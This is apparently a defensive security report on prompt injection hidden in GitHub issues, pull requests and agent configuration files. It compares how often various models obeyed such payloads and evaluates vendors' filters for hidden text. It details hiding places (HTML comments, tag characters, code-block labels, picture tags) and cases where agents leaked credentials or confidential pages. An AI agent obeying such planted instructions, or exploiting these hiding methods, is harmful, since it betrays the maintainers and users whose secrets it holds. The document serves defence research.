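Haiku and Sonnet often completed the task and pointed out the injection, Haiku in 12 cases and Sonnet in 24. This is better than refusing, because the work gets done and the maintainer learns that there is hidden text to delete. Opus never mentioned an injection in the 21 items it answered, and Terra mentioned one in only three of 43. A project using either model could be under attack for months without learning of it from the agent.

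Khodayari and colleagues replayed injections from web pages against 13 models. Some models followed an injection even while explicitly warning about it, so a warning does not prove that an agent is safe.

### Small models and triage

A triage agent runs on every new issue, including spam and duplicates, so its cost and speed matter more than those of an agent that writes code a few times a day. Nakibly and Babo point out that small, fast models are the natural choice. Luna obeyed the attacker's instructions in seven of the 17 attacks on triage agents (41%), which accounted for all but one of its eight failures.

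Model size only roughly predicts whether a model will obey hidden instructions. In the web study by Khodayari and colleagues, small models obeyed 4.2% of the time, compared with 1.2% for large models and 0.6% for closed-source ones. But Haiku, the smallest of the three Claude models, obeyed none of the 43 GitHub attacks.

OpenAI's tests and Anthropic's benchmark, described below, rank OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models in opposite orders. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports OpenAI's average success rates for indirect attacks as 3.77% for Sol, the most capable model in the family, 3.32% for Terra and 2.94% for Luna, making Luna the safest of the three by this measure. A project choosing a model for triage would learn more from trying harmless injections in its own workflow than from either ranking.

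### What the counts can bear

A model that scores 0 out of 43 may still obey some attacks. If it obeys a fraction *p* of attacks like these, the chance that it obeys none of 43 is (1 − *p*)^43, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 6.7%. The result therefore rules out rates above roughly 7% at the usual 95% confidence, but not a rate of 3% or 5%. An attacker can open another issue for free, so a model that obeys one attack in twenty is still a risk to a project that holds valuable secrets.

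The hidden instructions succeeded against Luna 8 times out of 43, or 19% (95% interval roughly 10% to 33%). The gap between Luna and each of the other models is unlikely to be due to chance. If Luna and another model were equally susceptible, all eight successes would fall on Luna less than 1% of the time.

These calculations treat the 43 attacks as independent, but eleven are copies of the same June issue, and Luna obeyed none of them. Without these eleven, Luna's rate rises to 8 out of 32, or 25%, with an interval of about 13% to 42%. For the other four models, the upper limit rises from 7% to about 9%. Some of the remaining attacks are also near-copies, so the real uncertainty is even greater.

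Nakibly and Babo ran each item only once per model and judged multi-step attacks by the first step alone, so a model that began by reading a file and would have leaked it at the next step counted as resisting. The replay left out any defences that the projects' own software adds. It included no Google model, although four of the 43 attacks were on gemini-cli.

The statistical limits apply only to the conditions tested. *Injection-Execution Dissociation* (2026), which studies attacks on agents that keep a memory between sessions, initially screened 21 models and found no data theft in 210 runs, so it puts the upper limit on the theft rate at 1.43%. But the agents in that screen had no malicious document to retrieve. When the researchers supplied one, four Gemini models each sent out data in one to ten of their ten runs.

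### Attacks written for a particular model

The attackers mostly could not have tested the 43 attacks on the models in the replay. The oldest attack predates all five models, and few of the payloads were tailored even to the project's own tools. Resisting attacks that people happened to post is a weaker test than resisting someone who keeps rewriting an attack until it works.

Anthropic's benchmark measures the second situation more closely, by counting how often an attacker succeeds within 15 attempts. Schneier (2026), in *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, quotes rates of 2.0% for Claude Opus 5, 20.0% for Sol, 30.4% for Terra and 43.9% for Luna. Terra obeyed none of the GitHub attacks, but a persistent attacker succeeded against it almost a third of the time. Anthropic produced these figures for its competitors' models as well as its own, so the exact gaps deserve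 some caution.

Even Opus 5 may be much easier to attack with a method designed for the product it runs in. Willison (2026) reports that Johann Rehberger found an attack on Claude Code running Opus 5. Rehberger claims it works 80% of the time despite the tool's "auto mode", which is meant to protect users from prompt injection.

*Beyond the Payload* (2026) tested attacks built for coding agents and planted in a repository's files. In OpenAI's Codex with GPT-5.5, the attacks succeeded 45.0% of the time when the user asked the agent to run the tests and 15.0% when the user asked it to fix a bug. In Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, the rates were 12.5% and 2.6%. Success also depended heavily on the software around the model. When the task was to run the tests, attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 51.3% of the time in Codex but only 11.8% in OpenCode, another coding agent. The system prompts and imitation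 tools in the GitHub replay could therefore have shifted its results substantially in either direction.

### GitInject's tests on live workflows

In *GitInject*, Isbarov, Suleymanov and colleagues (2026) ran real agent workflows in temporary GitHub repositories instead of using imitation tools. They posted each attack as an outsider would and checked the results through GitHub's API. When an attack aimed to make a reviewer overlook a flaw, a language model judged the review and the researchers checked every verdict. They tested eleven attacks on five workflows, built on agents from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Cline, and ran each combination five times. All the workflows started without a maintainer's approval.

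At least one serious attack worked against every provider. Of the 23 combinations of attack and workflow, 15 succeeded with at least one model. How the payload reached the agent made the biggest difference:

| Model | Through a pull request or issue body | Through a configuration file |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 2 |
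| GPT-4o-mini | 2 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5 | 0 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 of 2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

Projects keep standing instructions for their agents in a configuration file named CLAUDE.md, AGENTS.md or GEMINI.md. An outsider can add one to a pull request, and the agent that reviews the request loads it as if the project had written it. Attacks through these files worked in 14 of 18 cases, compared with 4 of 30 for text in a pull request or issue body. In 10 of 14 direct comparisons, the same payload succeeded through the file and failed through the body. Most of these models have evidently become better at refusing a stranger's instructions, but this doesn't help when the software presents the stranger's text as the project's own.

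The two attacks that used issue bodies were the least successful. One was a request for a token, which failed against all three agents tested. The other was a request for a list of the owner's private repositories, and only Cline's agent, running GPT-4o-mini, supplied the list.

The table leaves out one attack that worked with all four providers. The attacker fills a pull request's description to GitHub's size limit and gets the agent to write a very long response, without using a suspicious command that the model could refuse. Each attack costs the project about $1.11.

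On GitHub, each combination had the same outcome in all five runs. Five runs are few, though, and Isbarov and colleagues note that a score of 0 out of 5 is compatible with a true rate as high as 43.4%. They also had a model rewrite two of the attacks on Sonnet 4.5 in ten ways. Every version failed in the pull request body and worked in the configuration file, so the result did not depend on one wording.

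GitInject also shows that simulators can miss attacks that work on live workflows. Of 14 such attacks, one established simulator rated ten as safe and two others rated all 14 as safe, because the simulated machines lacked the credentials that real ones contain. The GitHub replay mostly avoids this problem because it counted the commands a model asked to run, but it cannot show whether those commands would have reached anything valuable.

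Isbarov and colleagues describe none of their payloads as hidden, so their results show how models respond to a stranger's instructions in general.

### Whether hiding the text changes the response

A model receives an HTML comment's markers along with its text, and the markers could affect how it responds. It might treat the comment as a note from the project's maintainers and give it more weight, or it might have learned to associate instructions in comments with attacks. Invisible Unicode is different because Graves found that models rarely decode it unprompted.

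Nobody appears to have measured whether hiding an instruction in GitHub text changes whether models obey it. The replay had no run in which the same payload was visible. In the closest test, Mayraz's CamoLeak, Copilot Chat followed an instruction both in plain view and inside a hidden comment, but that was one informal trial of a 2025 product.

Studies of other kinds of text answer only part of the question. *When Skills Lie* (2026) shows that instructions in an HTML comment can influence a model when they appear in a skill file, which an agent loads as guidance. A short system prompt that described such files as untrusted and forbade sensitive actions prevented the malicious tool calls. *ResumeShield* (2026) compared hidden with visible payloads in job applications, but it measured how well detectors caught them. The detectors found every hidden payload but only four of the eight in plain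 text.

In the web study by Khodayari and colleagues, models obeyed 3.9% of the time when they received a page as plain text, 1.1% as HTML, and 0.2% as the raw response from the server. Markup around an instruction may weaken it, but the raw versions are also much longer, and the researchers warn that small models often failed to produce any usable answer to them.

Someone could directly test whether concealment reduces compliance by repeating the replay with the comment markers deleted and the words left in place, and by asking each model for many responses per item instead of one. This would take little effort because Nakibly and Babo have published the hidden text of every attack. Luna would be the most informative model to test first, because the other four show no compliance that concealment could reduce.

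## Stripping hidden text before the agent reads it

A *stripping filter* removes hidden text from an issue, pull request or comment before the agent reads it, so the model cannot obey instructions in the removed text. The filter protects a small triage model as well as a large one because it runs before any model does. Its protection depends on which hidden text it detects and whether all of the agent's input passes through it.

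### Two ways to build a filter

The filter should clean an issue before the software around the agent combines it with the developer's instructions, because those instructions may contain legitimate markup that the filter could remove. The filter changes only the agent's copy, so the original stays on GitHub for people and other programs.

In one design, the developer lists the places where text can hide, such as HTML comments and tag characters, and a filter deletes whatever it finds there. Everything else passes as the author typed it, so the agent keeps the links, tables and code samples it may need. But the filter misses text hidden anywhere not on the list.

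The other design passes on only what the rendered page shows. GitHub's API can return an issue as HTML that GitHub has already converted and sanitised. The filter collects the text that a browser would display from this HTML and ignores the rest, including link addresses and image descriptions, so it can drop hidden text without recognising the trick used to hide it. However, invisible Unicode characters, white formulas and folded sections are still present as text in the rendered HTML, so this design also needs a short list of things to delete. It also loses useful text, such as the addresses of links that a person could click.

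### One issue through both filters

The raw text of this harmless issue contains the names of three fruits, none of which appears on the rendered page:

```
The export button fails for `List<int>` columns.

<!-- The first fruit is apple. -->

![Screenshot of the error. The second fruit is pear.](error.png)

It worked until I followed [this guide](/wiki/export?fruit=plum).
```

A maintainer sees a sentence, a screenshot and another sentence with a link. A filter that deletes HTML comments and invisible characters removes the apple and leaves the other two:

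```
The export button fails for `List<int>` columns.

![Screenshot of the error. The second fruit is pear.](error.png)

It worked until I followed [this guide](/wiki/export?fruit=plum).
```

A filter that passes on only the displayed text removes all three:

```
The export button fails for List<int> columns.

It worked until I followed this guide.
```

The second result is safer, but it omits which guide the reporter followed and the fact that there was a screenshot. A labelling agent doesn't need either, but a coding agent that has to find the fault would probably do worse without the guide. A project could therefore reasonably use the strict filter for triage and the looser one for agents that a maintainer starts after reading the issue.

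A maintainer can test the filter by posting the same issue in a private repository and asking the agent to name every fruit in it. Each fruit in the answer shows a hiding place that the filter misses. A missing fruit is weaker evidence that the filter works there, since the model may have received the word and failed to list it.

### What the vendors' filters remove

Microsoft (2026) reports injection attempts in public repositories that use agents from several vendors, including one payload inside an HTML comment. The vendors' protection against such comments varies considerably.

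GitHub says in its documentation that it filters hidden characters before passing user input to Copilot cloud agent. Its only example is text entered as an HTML comment in an issue or pull request comment, which the agent does not receive. The example doesn't cover pull request descriptions or files in the repository, so it is unclear from the documentation whether hidden text in those reaches the agent.

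Anthropic is more specific, saying in its documentation that Claude Code Action strips HTML comments, invisible characters, Markdown image descriptions, hidden HTML attributes and HTML entities. An *attribute* is a setting inside an HTML tag, and some attributes hold text that the page does not normally display. *Entities* are codes that a browser turns into ordinary characters, so an author can use them to hide a word from a simple search. Anthropic warns that new ways around the filtering may emerge and recommends reviewing text from outsiders in its raw form before Claude processes it.

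GitHub's MCP server, which lets AI assistants read GitHub, has a filter whose code anyone can inspect. GitHub (2025) announced in December that the server now filters text from issues and pull requests by default. The filter removes invisible characters, unsafe HTML and text hidden in the line that opens a code block. That line can include a label, normally the name of a programming language, which GitHub uses to colour the code but does not display. In GitHub's example, the label contains a request for a list of the user's private repositories, and the filter passes on only the line of code below it.

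A copy of the code from February 2026 on Glama, a directory of MCP servers, shows a mixture of the two designs:

- For HTML, the filter has a list of 29 permitted tags and drops all others. HTML comments are not on the list, and the library that applies it discards them by default.
- For invisible characters, it has a list of code points to delete. The list includes the tag characters and the mathematical signs that Rehberger used, but not variation selectors.
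- For code blocks, it keeps a label only if it is a single word of up to 48 characters. The function looks for blocks that open with backticks, so a project that copies it should add tildes, which Markdown also accepts.

The HTML list permits image descriptions. Markdown links also pass, because an HTML filter treats them as ordinary text. The server would therefore remove the apple from the example above but leave the pear and the plum.

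GitHub Agentic Workflows, GitHub's system for running agents in Actions, can read issues through the same server, and text read that way should get the same cleaning. GitHub also documents a lockdown mode that selects text by author for these workflows. It is unclear whether the workflows also clean text that reaches the prompt by another route.

Gemini CLI Action does not appear to have a documented filter for hidden text. Nakibly and Babo say the agents in Google's own gemini-cli repository received the raw text of issue #28575, including the hidden comment. After researchers used visible text to extract a key from the action, Google added "guardrail prompts", according to SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection*. These are further instructions to the model, so hidden text would still reach it.

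| Agent software | HTML comments | Invisible characters | Image descriptions | Link addresses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copilot cloud agent | Removed | Removed, types unspecified | Fixed in some form, according to Khan | Unknown |
| Claude Code Action | Removed | Removed | Removed from Markdown images | Not on the documented list |
| GitHub's MCP server | Removed | Tag characters and some others removed | Kept | Kept |
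| GitHub Agentic Workflows | As the MCP server, for text read through it | As the MCP server | As the MCP server | As the MCP server |
| Gemini CLI Action | No filter found | No filter found | No filter found | No filter found |

"Unknown" and "no filter found" mean that neither documentation nor published code establishes whether a filter exists, so one may be present. The first two rows rely on the vendors' own descriptions, and researchers have twice found Copilot's filter incomplete.

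### Two findings about Copilot's filter

In August 2025, Trail of Bits found that GitHub stripped HTML comments before passing an issue to Copilot. Text in a `<picture>` element still got through because the filter left the `<source>` and `<img>` tags inside it. Filters that delete known hiding places typically fail this way. Trail of Bits does not report a fix. The list of permitted tags in GitHub's MCP server has no `<source>` tag, so that server should now remove much of what Copilot received, but there is no evidence that Copilot cloud agent uses the same list.

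The second finding is harder to explain because it concerns HTML comments, the one hiding place that GitHub specifically documents as covered. Security engineer Aonan Guan worked on it with Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University. ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control* (2026) reproduces Guan's April 15 post, which describes an issue with a harmless visible request and instructions hidden in an HTML comment. After somebody assigned the issue to Copilot, Copilot carried out the hidden instructions and put the result, including credentials, in a pull request.

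GitHub at first closed the report, calling the problem a known issue without significant security risk and telling Guan that it could not reproduce it. Guan replied with evidence from Copilot's code that GitHub had meant to keep such credentials from the agent. GitHub then reopened the report, paid him $500 and described the cause as an "architectural limitation", in which one process on the machine can inspect another and read its credentials. It was exploring ways to restrict this. The replies that Guan quotes do not mention HTML comments, so they do not explain why the filter failed or whether GitHub has fixed it.

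A later change to Copilot may have broken a filter that had worked. The order of the findings supports this, since Trail of Bits saw comments removed in August 2025 and Guan published the opposite result eight months later, though he doesn't give the date of his test. GitHub said it could not reproduce the problem, which would also fit a fault it had already repaired, but it may have meant only the exposed credentials. GitHub has not confirmed that a change broke the filter.

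The comment may instead have reached Copilot by an unfiltered route. Other Copilot products had such routes, as CamoLeak showed for Copilot Chat and RoguePilot for Codespaces. But Guan's issue reached the agent through assignment, the route that GitHub's documentation covers. This explanation would therefore require filtering to differ within that route, such as between issues assigned on the website and issues assigned through the API, and no published evidence shows such a difference.

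Copilot could also have received a clean version and then fetched the raw issue itself, since Guan found an MCP server with GitHub credentials running beside the agent and the firewall allowed connections to github.com. Guan does not report such a fetch. If Copilot had used a current version of GitHub's own MCP server, the server's default cleaning should have removed the comment too.

A regression best fits the published facts, but the evidence for it is mainly two dates. Copilot's session log, which administrators can read, might show whether the agent fetched the issue again. A project that relies on the filter should repeat the fruit test periodically, since a single successful test would not catch a later regression.

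### Text that reaches the agent another way

A filter protects only the input that passes through it. By August 2025, GitHub was stripping HTML comments for its coding agent, two months after Mayraz showed that Copilot Chat obeyed them. Anthropic has a similar gap between products. Claude Code Action strips hidden text, but Guan found that Claude Code Security Review, a separate Anthropic action, put pull request titles into the prompt without cleaning them. Anthropic told him that this action was "not designed to be hardened against prompt injection".

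Titles, descriptions, comments, reviews, commit messages and repository files can all reach an agent separately, and a developer who cleans an issue's body may forget the comments below it. GitHub's announcement about its MCP server mentions text in issues and pull requests but not files, so a hidden note in a README may still reach an assistant that reads the file through that server. Removing HTML comments from every file would be a poor fix, because a coding agent that edits a web page needs to see them.

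An agent with a shell and access to GitHub's API can also request the issue again and get the raw Markdown, including the hidden text. This can happen during ordinary work. A coding agent might reload the thread to look for new comments, and a deduplication agent searches old issues, where most of the payloads in the census remained online.

Developers can close this gap by giving the agent a tool that reads issues through the filter and withholding general tools for running commands or fetching URLs. This is practical for triage, where the agent needs little more than the issue text and a way to add labels. A coding agent usually needs a shell to build and test code, so its developers would have to block requests to GitHub's API at the network level, which may interfere with its work.

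### Instructions in plain sight

Stripping hidden text leaves visible instructions in place. In another case Microsoft observed, somebody opened an issue asking for "diagnostic telemetry" in a fork of a well-known documentation project. The issue gave the project's AI bot step-by-step instructions to find a page, add a piece of HTML and open a pull request. The bot added the HTML, which would have sent visitors' session tokens to the attacker if a maintainer had merged the change and published the page. Microsoft believes the attacker was using the fork to test payloads. It does not describe the request as hidden, and a filter for hidden text would have passed it on as a feature request.

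Microsoft also tested Claude Code Action, which has the most detailed documented filter of the five products. In a laboratory setup, its researchers used a prompt disguised as a compliance review to make Claude read the workflow's API key. The instructions were plain text that could appear in any issue. Anthropic mitigated the problem on May 5, 2026, six days after the report, by blocking access to the files that contained the key.

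SamMorrowDrums, who requested the MCP server's filter, wrote that it "doesn't prevent such attacks" but should make any attempt visible to a user who checks what the agent has read before approving a command or a change. For agents that run without such checks, SamMorrowDrums advised developers to treat all input from the server as potentially hostile.

A filter therefore helps most where a maintainer has to assign each issue, because the attacker then has to put the payload where the maintainer may see it. Microsoft's main recommendation for such workflows is that an agent should never combine untrusted input, access to secrets, and the ability to change things or communicate externally. Microsoft also advises projects to limit every token, to state in the system prompt that outside text is data, and to adopt the isolation used in GitHub Agentic Workflows. None of these four recommendations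 is a stripping filter.

### What stripping gains

Within its limits, the filter works well on attacks that people have posted. When Nakibly and Babo replayed attacks with the HTML comments removed, no model obeyed them, though the design made this nearly certain. They also removed the comments themselves instead of using a vendor's product, so the result applies only to a filter that never fails.

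Stripping hidden text also got more legitimate work done, because Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 left far fewer items unanswered. So a project whose model tends to refuse suspicious input has a reason to use a filter even if the model never obeys an attack.

Claude Haiku 5.5 and Sonnet often pointed out injections in the replay, and the project loses that warning if hidden text is stripped first. The filter can make up for this by recording what it removes, though most of the record would be uninteresting because very little hidden text on GitHub is meant for an agent.

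### What stripping costs

A filter that deletes all HTML comments also deletes the notes that projects write to agents on purpose. Even excluding markers that only scripts read, these notes outnumber the attacks in the census by about 40 to one. Teams that use a comment to ask their AI reviewer to write in Japanese would get reviews in its default language, and outside contributors' agents might miss a request to identify themselves.

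The largest group of markers, 551, comes from the aidevops tools, whose AI workers have instructions to skip any block between a hidden start marker and a hidden end marker. If a filter removes the markers but leaves the block, the workers will read the text that the project wanted them to ignore. Markers that scripts read are safer, because a filter on the model's input doesn't affect a script that fetches the raw text. The script would still break if the platform removed the markers before the script fetched the text.

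Stripping hidden text would have removed first-party markers from only one of the 32 repositories with an attack in the census, microsoft/agent-framework. A project that has never written hidden notes to an agent loses little by stripping hidden text, and its agent no longer has to read the template guidance meant for people filling in the form.

Careless filters also damage visible text. In *fix*, an April 2026 pull request to GitHub's MCP server, the developer lawrence3699 reports that the server's HTML filter silently removes parts of code samples, even inside code blocks. Several programming languages write types in angle brackets, as in `List<int>`, and the filter mistakes `<int>` for an HTML tag. An agent could then try to fix a bug in code that differs from what the reporter wrote. The proposed change would make the filter leave angle brackets in fenced code blocks alone. Other developers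 can avoid the problem by using a Markdown parser to find the code and filtering only the text outside it.

Removing image descriptions, as Claude Code Action does, has a smaller drawback. If the agent cannot open a screenshot, it loses the only description of what the image shows, so a reporter who wants Claude to know the error message should also type it in the visible text.

Projects can also move most of their own hidden notes elsewhere. A reviewer's language can go in a settings file, and a label can show that a worker has claimed an issue. Teams that assign issues to Copilot cloud agent may have to do this, because GitHub documents no exception for HTML comments from project members.

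## Filtering by author and showing reviewers the raw text

A filter that deletes all hidden text removes maintainers' notes as well as strangers' malicious instructions. To keep the notes, developers can filter by author or pass all the text to the model marked as untrusted. They can also show the hidden text to a person before the agent starts.

### Keeping hidden text from insiders only

GitHub's API returns an *author association* with every issue, pull request and comment. This label gives the author's relation to the repository, such as owner, member of the organisation that owns it, collaborator, contributor (someone whose changes the project has accepted) or none. A filter by author checks this label. If the project trusts the author, the agent gets the whole text. Otherwise, the filter strips the hidden parts and passes on the rest.

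Nakibly and Babo recommend this over stripping all hidden text, and their own data on who wrote what mostly support them.

| Author's relation to the repository | First-party markers | Content override | Defensive notices | Attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner, member or collaborator | 1,135 | 132 | 146 | 6 |
| Contributor | 299 | 181 | 150 | 0 |
| None | 3 | 29 | 34 | 29 |
| The project's own bot | 53 | – | – | – |
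| Account deleted or unavailable | 29 | 32 | 15 | 8 |

The last three columns use the associations that GitHub reported in November 2026, when some accounts no longer existed. At the time of the attacks, 13 of the 43 came from the repository owner's account, and eleven of those were the identical June issues that asked agents to star the owner's projects. A filter that blocks text from strangers would have removed the payload from 30 of the 32 attacks other than those eleven.

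The label describes trust within one repository, as the June issues show. Those issues targeted the agents of other developers who might take on the work, and those developers did not know the owner. An editor assistant should therefore rely on the label only in repositories that its user's own team controls.

Trusted accounts can also post text written by outsiders. The Kings_Herald bot files issues for Discord users, so GitHub records the bot's account as the author of what they wrote. A triage agent can cause the same problem. The attacker in Google's adk-python wanted the project's agent to post a comment saying that a bot had verified the change. If the agent had obeyed, the false claim would have appeared under the account the agent uses, and an author filter would probably have let the next agent read it as the project's own. A project should put a bot on its trusted list only if the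 bot does not repeat what strangers write.

GitHub labels a member of an organisation as a contributor if the membership is private. A fifth of the first-party markers came from people with this label, whom Nakibly and Babo identified as project leads from the commit history. A filter that trusts only owners, members and collaborators would delete those markers. Trusting all contributors would keep them, but an attacker could get the label by having a typo fix merged, although none of the 43 attacks is known to have come from an account with it.

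A list of named accounts avoids the ambiguity if somebody keeps it up to date. Another option is to test for write access, as GitHub does for comments to Copilot cloud agent. GitHub's rule is stricter than the one Nakibly and Babo propose, because it withholds an outsider's whole comment, including the visible part. The agent may then miss a user's explanation of how to reproduce the bug.

### Template text under an outsider's name

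An author filter would delete the project's own hidden template notes from an outsider's pull request, because template text appears under the name of whoever opens it.

The loss from deleting the note depends on whose agent it is for. A note meant to make the contributor's agent identify itself has already served its purpose by the time the project's agent reads the pull request, so deleting it loses nothing. But if the note is for the project's AI reviewer, the reviewer never sees it on pull requests from outsiders.

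The filter can keep such notes by comparing each hidden passage with the project's templates, as Nakibly and Babo did for their census. Their check missed 50 items in which an outside contributor's post contained the project's text. In 18 of these, the template text appeared alongside other hidden text, and the check removed an item only if all of its hidden text matched. A filter that compares passages one at a time would avoid this problem. The check found no matching template for the other 32. Of these, 15 were in repositories with no template file where GitHub looks for one, 16 matched no version of the template, and one was in a repository that Nakibly and Babo could not fetch.

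A filter also needs stricter matching than a census. Under the census's rule of 85% shared words, an outsider could add 17 new words, enough for a short instruction, to a notice of 100 distinct words and still pass. Under its rule for passages that contain the whole template, an outsider could append a payload as long as the notice. These rules do little harm in a count, since a person reviewed the remaining items and nobody was trying to beat the rules. A filter should accept only an exact match apart from spacing, and should also compare against older versions of the template, because a pull request keeps the version that was current when somebody opened it.

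### Forged first-party markers

An author filter protects the model, but scripts read many first-party markers directly from the raw text. These scripts need their own check, because a marker is ordinary text that anyone who can comment can copy. For example, the number in an aidevops claim distinguishes it from other claims but does not prove who posted it.

Markers that grant permission are the most attractive to forge. In 10 projects, Nakibly and Babo found 47 markers that record an approval, a readiness to merge or a bypassed check, with wording such as "VERDICT: APPROVE" or "gate-bypassed". Two families of tools, fkst and aitm, wrote 32 of these. Conventional software reads those 32, so neither a model that resists injection nor a filter on the model's input would prevent forged versions from working.

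Nakibly and Babo saw no attack that copied a marker a project really uses. They did not audit the code that reads the markers, so it is unknown how many of the ten projects would act on a forgery. The lack of forgeries is only mildly reassuring, because attackers in the census favoured well-known projects, while the typical project with first-party markers has one star. Only microsoft/agent-framework had both attacks and markers, and the fake note there did not imitate the project's format. A forger would also probably post in a comment, and the census covers comments poorly.

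The script or agent can fix this by looking up who posted the marker and ignoring it unless the account is on the project's list. For anything that grants permission, Nakibly and Babo prefer a visible signal that only maintainers can set, such as a label or a check status. Triage agents normally apply labels, and several attackers asked them to do so, so the triage agent's tool should not be able to apply a label that grants permission.

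Checking the author does not help if the attacker can edit a trusted person's text. RyotaK's attack on Claude Code Action did this with a stolen token that allowed editing issues.

### Marking outside text as untrusted

The software around the agent can keep a stranger's text and tell the model that a stranger wrote it. Microsoft's version, called *spotlighting*, puts delimiters around the outside text. Marking text doesn't require a list of places where instructions can be hidden, and it applies to visible instructions as well as hidden ones. The model can also still read a reporter's link addresses and image descriptions.

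A flaw in one of Microsoft's own products shows how marking can fail. Azure DevOps is Microsoft's service for hosting code, running builds and tracking work. Microsoft publishes an MCP server that lets an AI agent read and operate the service with its user's permissions. According to *Microsoft Azure DevOps MCP Flaw* (The Hacker News, 2026), the security company Manifold Security reported in July 2026 that hidden text in pull requests could take over a reviewer's agent.

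As on GitHub, the web page doesn't show HTML comments in a pull request description, but the API returns them. The MCP server passed the description to the agent unchanged.

Microsoft had already added spotlighting to some of this server's tools. The tools that return wiki pages and build logs send their output through a shared function that adds the delimiters. The tool that returns a pull request does not call this function, and The Hacker News found that this was still the case when it checked the source code on July 21. Underhill (2026), in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents*, also reports that Microsoft marked pipeline and wiki content but not pull request descriptions.

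In Manifold's demonstration, a contributor to one project opened a normal-looking pull request with a hidden comment. When a reviewer with wider access asked an agent to review it, the agent did the following:

1. It started a pipeline in a different project.
2. It read a confidential wiki page that the contributor could not open.
3. It posted the page's contents as a comment on the pull request, where the contributor could read them.

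The attack worked with both Copilot CLI and Claude Code. Microsoft had covered the wiki tool, among others, but this didn't stop the attack, because the instructions came from the pull request and the wiki page supplied the secret.

For the attack to work, the reviewer needed access that the attacker lacked, and the agent had to be able to run its tools without asking for approval. Manifold confirmed that the agent had this permission in its test. A reviewer who had to approve each call might have noticed a pipeline starting in an unrelated project. An author filter would probably not have helped, since the attacker was a legitimate contributor to the project.

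Microsoft thanked Manifold and called the behaviour "a known class of AI risk". It pointed out that the attacker needs write access to a project and that a second person has to run an AI tool on the content. It advised customers to limit access to projects and to "review proposed changes before asking an AI tool to act on them". Limiting access is sound advice, but reviewing the changes is hard because the reviewer cannot see the instruction on the page. Microsoft did not say whether it would change the code.

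As of July 21, Microsoft had released no fix, The Hacker News had found no CVE entry, and nobody had publicly reported a real attack. Manifold tested only the version that runs on the user's machine. It said the cause was in the server's code, not in how agents connect to it. This suggests that the version Microsoft hosts has the same gap, but that is untested. InfoQ's *Azure DevOps Remote MCP Server Reaches GA* (2026) reports that Microsoft made the hosted version generally available in August, though Claude Code could not yet connect to it.

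### What marking can and cannot do

The Azure DevOps case offers evidence about coverage but little about how well marking works. Neither press account mentions a second run with the pull request description marked, so it is unknown whether the two agents would have resisted the attack if it had been. Underhill reports the researchers' view that spotlighting makes an attack harder without removing the risk. In *When Skills Lie*, a system prompt that described skill files as untrusted stopped the malicious tool calls, but that experiment did not involve pull requests.

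Coverage is the easier problem to fix. Microsoft's developers had to remember to call the marking function in each tool, and a tool that doesn't call it looks normal from the outside. If the server marked every tool's output by default, developers would have to deliberately exempt anything they wanted to leave unmarked. Until a vendor does this, a team can call each tool on a test item and check the output for the delimiters.

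Marking helps little when the agent's task is to carry out a stranger's request. A coding agent assigned to a feature request has to do what the issue asks, so a general rule against following instructions in the issue would leave it with nothing to do. The hidden part of the Kings_Herald issue was one more item in a list of features. The model would have needed to judge that the owner would not want it, and a delimiter doesn't provide that judgement. Marking would not have prevented Jha's attack either, because the comment contained no instruction and the harm came from the model believing a false value in it.

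### Views that reveal the raw text

Microsoft's advice to review changes first would work better if reviewers could easily see what the agent will read. They have a few ways to do so on GitHub.

Maintainers can read the Markdown source of an outsider's issue by opening it for editing and then cancelling. The text box shows HTML comments, link addresses and image descriptions, but invisible Unicode characters stay invisible.

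GitHub's command-line program, `gh`, can fetch the raw Markdown from the API. The following command prints the source of issue 123 and replaces every character outside ASCII with its code:

```
gh issue view 123 --json body --jq .body |
  python3 -c "import sys; print(ascii(sys.stdin.read()))"
```

Tag characters then appear as codes beginning with `\U000e00`. Accented letters and emoji also turn into codes, and line breaks appear as `\n`, so the output is hard to read but complete. The command covers only the issue's description, and comments need a separate request.

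Notification e-mails are a poor substitute for the raw text. In Legit Security's CamoLeak test, the pull request notification did not include the hidden text. Editor plug-ins and dashboards display issues differently, so a team can test its own tools by opening a private issue with one harmless word in an HTML comment and another in tag characters, then checking which words appear.

Reviewers get the most reliable view from a copy of the exact text that the software will send to the model, including text the agent would collect from other places, such as the comments or a linked file. They need to see it before the agent starts. For Copilot cloud agent, GitHub gives administrators session logs, which help with an investigation afterwards but don't let the person assigning the issue compare the displayed issue with the model's input beforehand.

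### How often a warning would be right

Few maintainers will open the source of every issue. Given the census numbers, though, a program that warns them when an item contains hidden text would not work well on its own.

Nakibly and Babo found hidden text in 4,902,477 of 142.7 million items, or 3.4%, after removing the markers of well-known bots. Only 43 of these items were attacks, so flagging every item with hidden text would produce about 114,000 warnings for each attack. A project that receives 1,000 new items a month would see about 34 warnings a month. At the average rate of attack, it would wait about 277 years for a warning about a real one, and its maintainers would stop reading the warnings long before then.

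Each further step in the census reduces the number of false alarms:

| The program warns about | Items | Known attacks among them | Warnings per attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any hidden text | 4,902,477 | 43 | 114,000 |
| Items the fast model flagged | 34,448 | 43 | 801 |
| Items the stronger model confirmed | 13,141 | 43 | 306 |
| The same, without template text | 5,251 | 43 | 122 |
| Only those labelled as attacks | 1,019 | 32 | 32 |

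Even in the last row, about 97% of the warnings are false, and the program misses a quarter of the known attacks. The earlier rows appear to miss none because Nakibly and Babo counted attacks only among the items that survived each step, so they cannot tell how many attacks the models rejected. Even if the true number of attacks were ten times the number they counted, warning about any hidden text would still produce more than 11,000 false warnings for each correct one.

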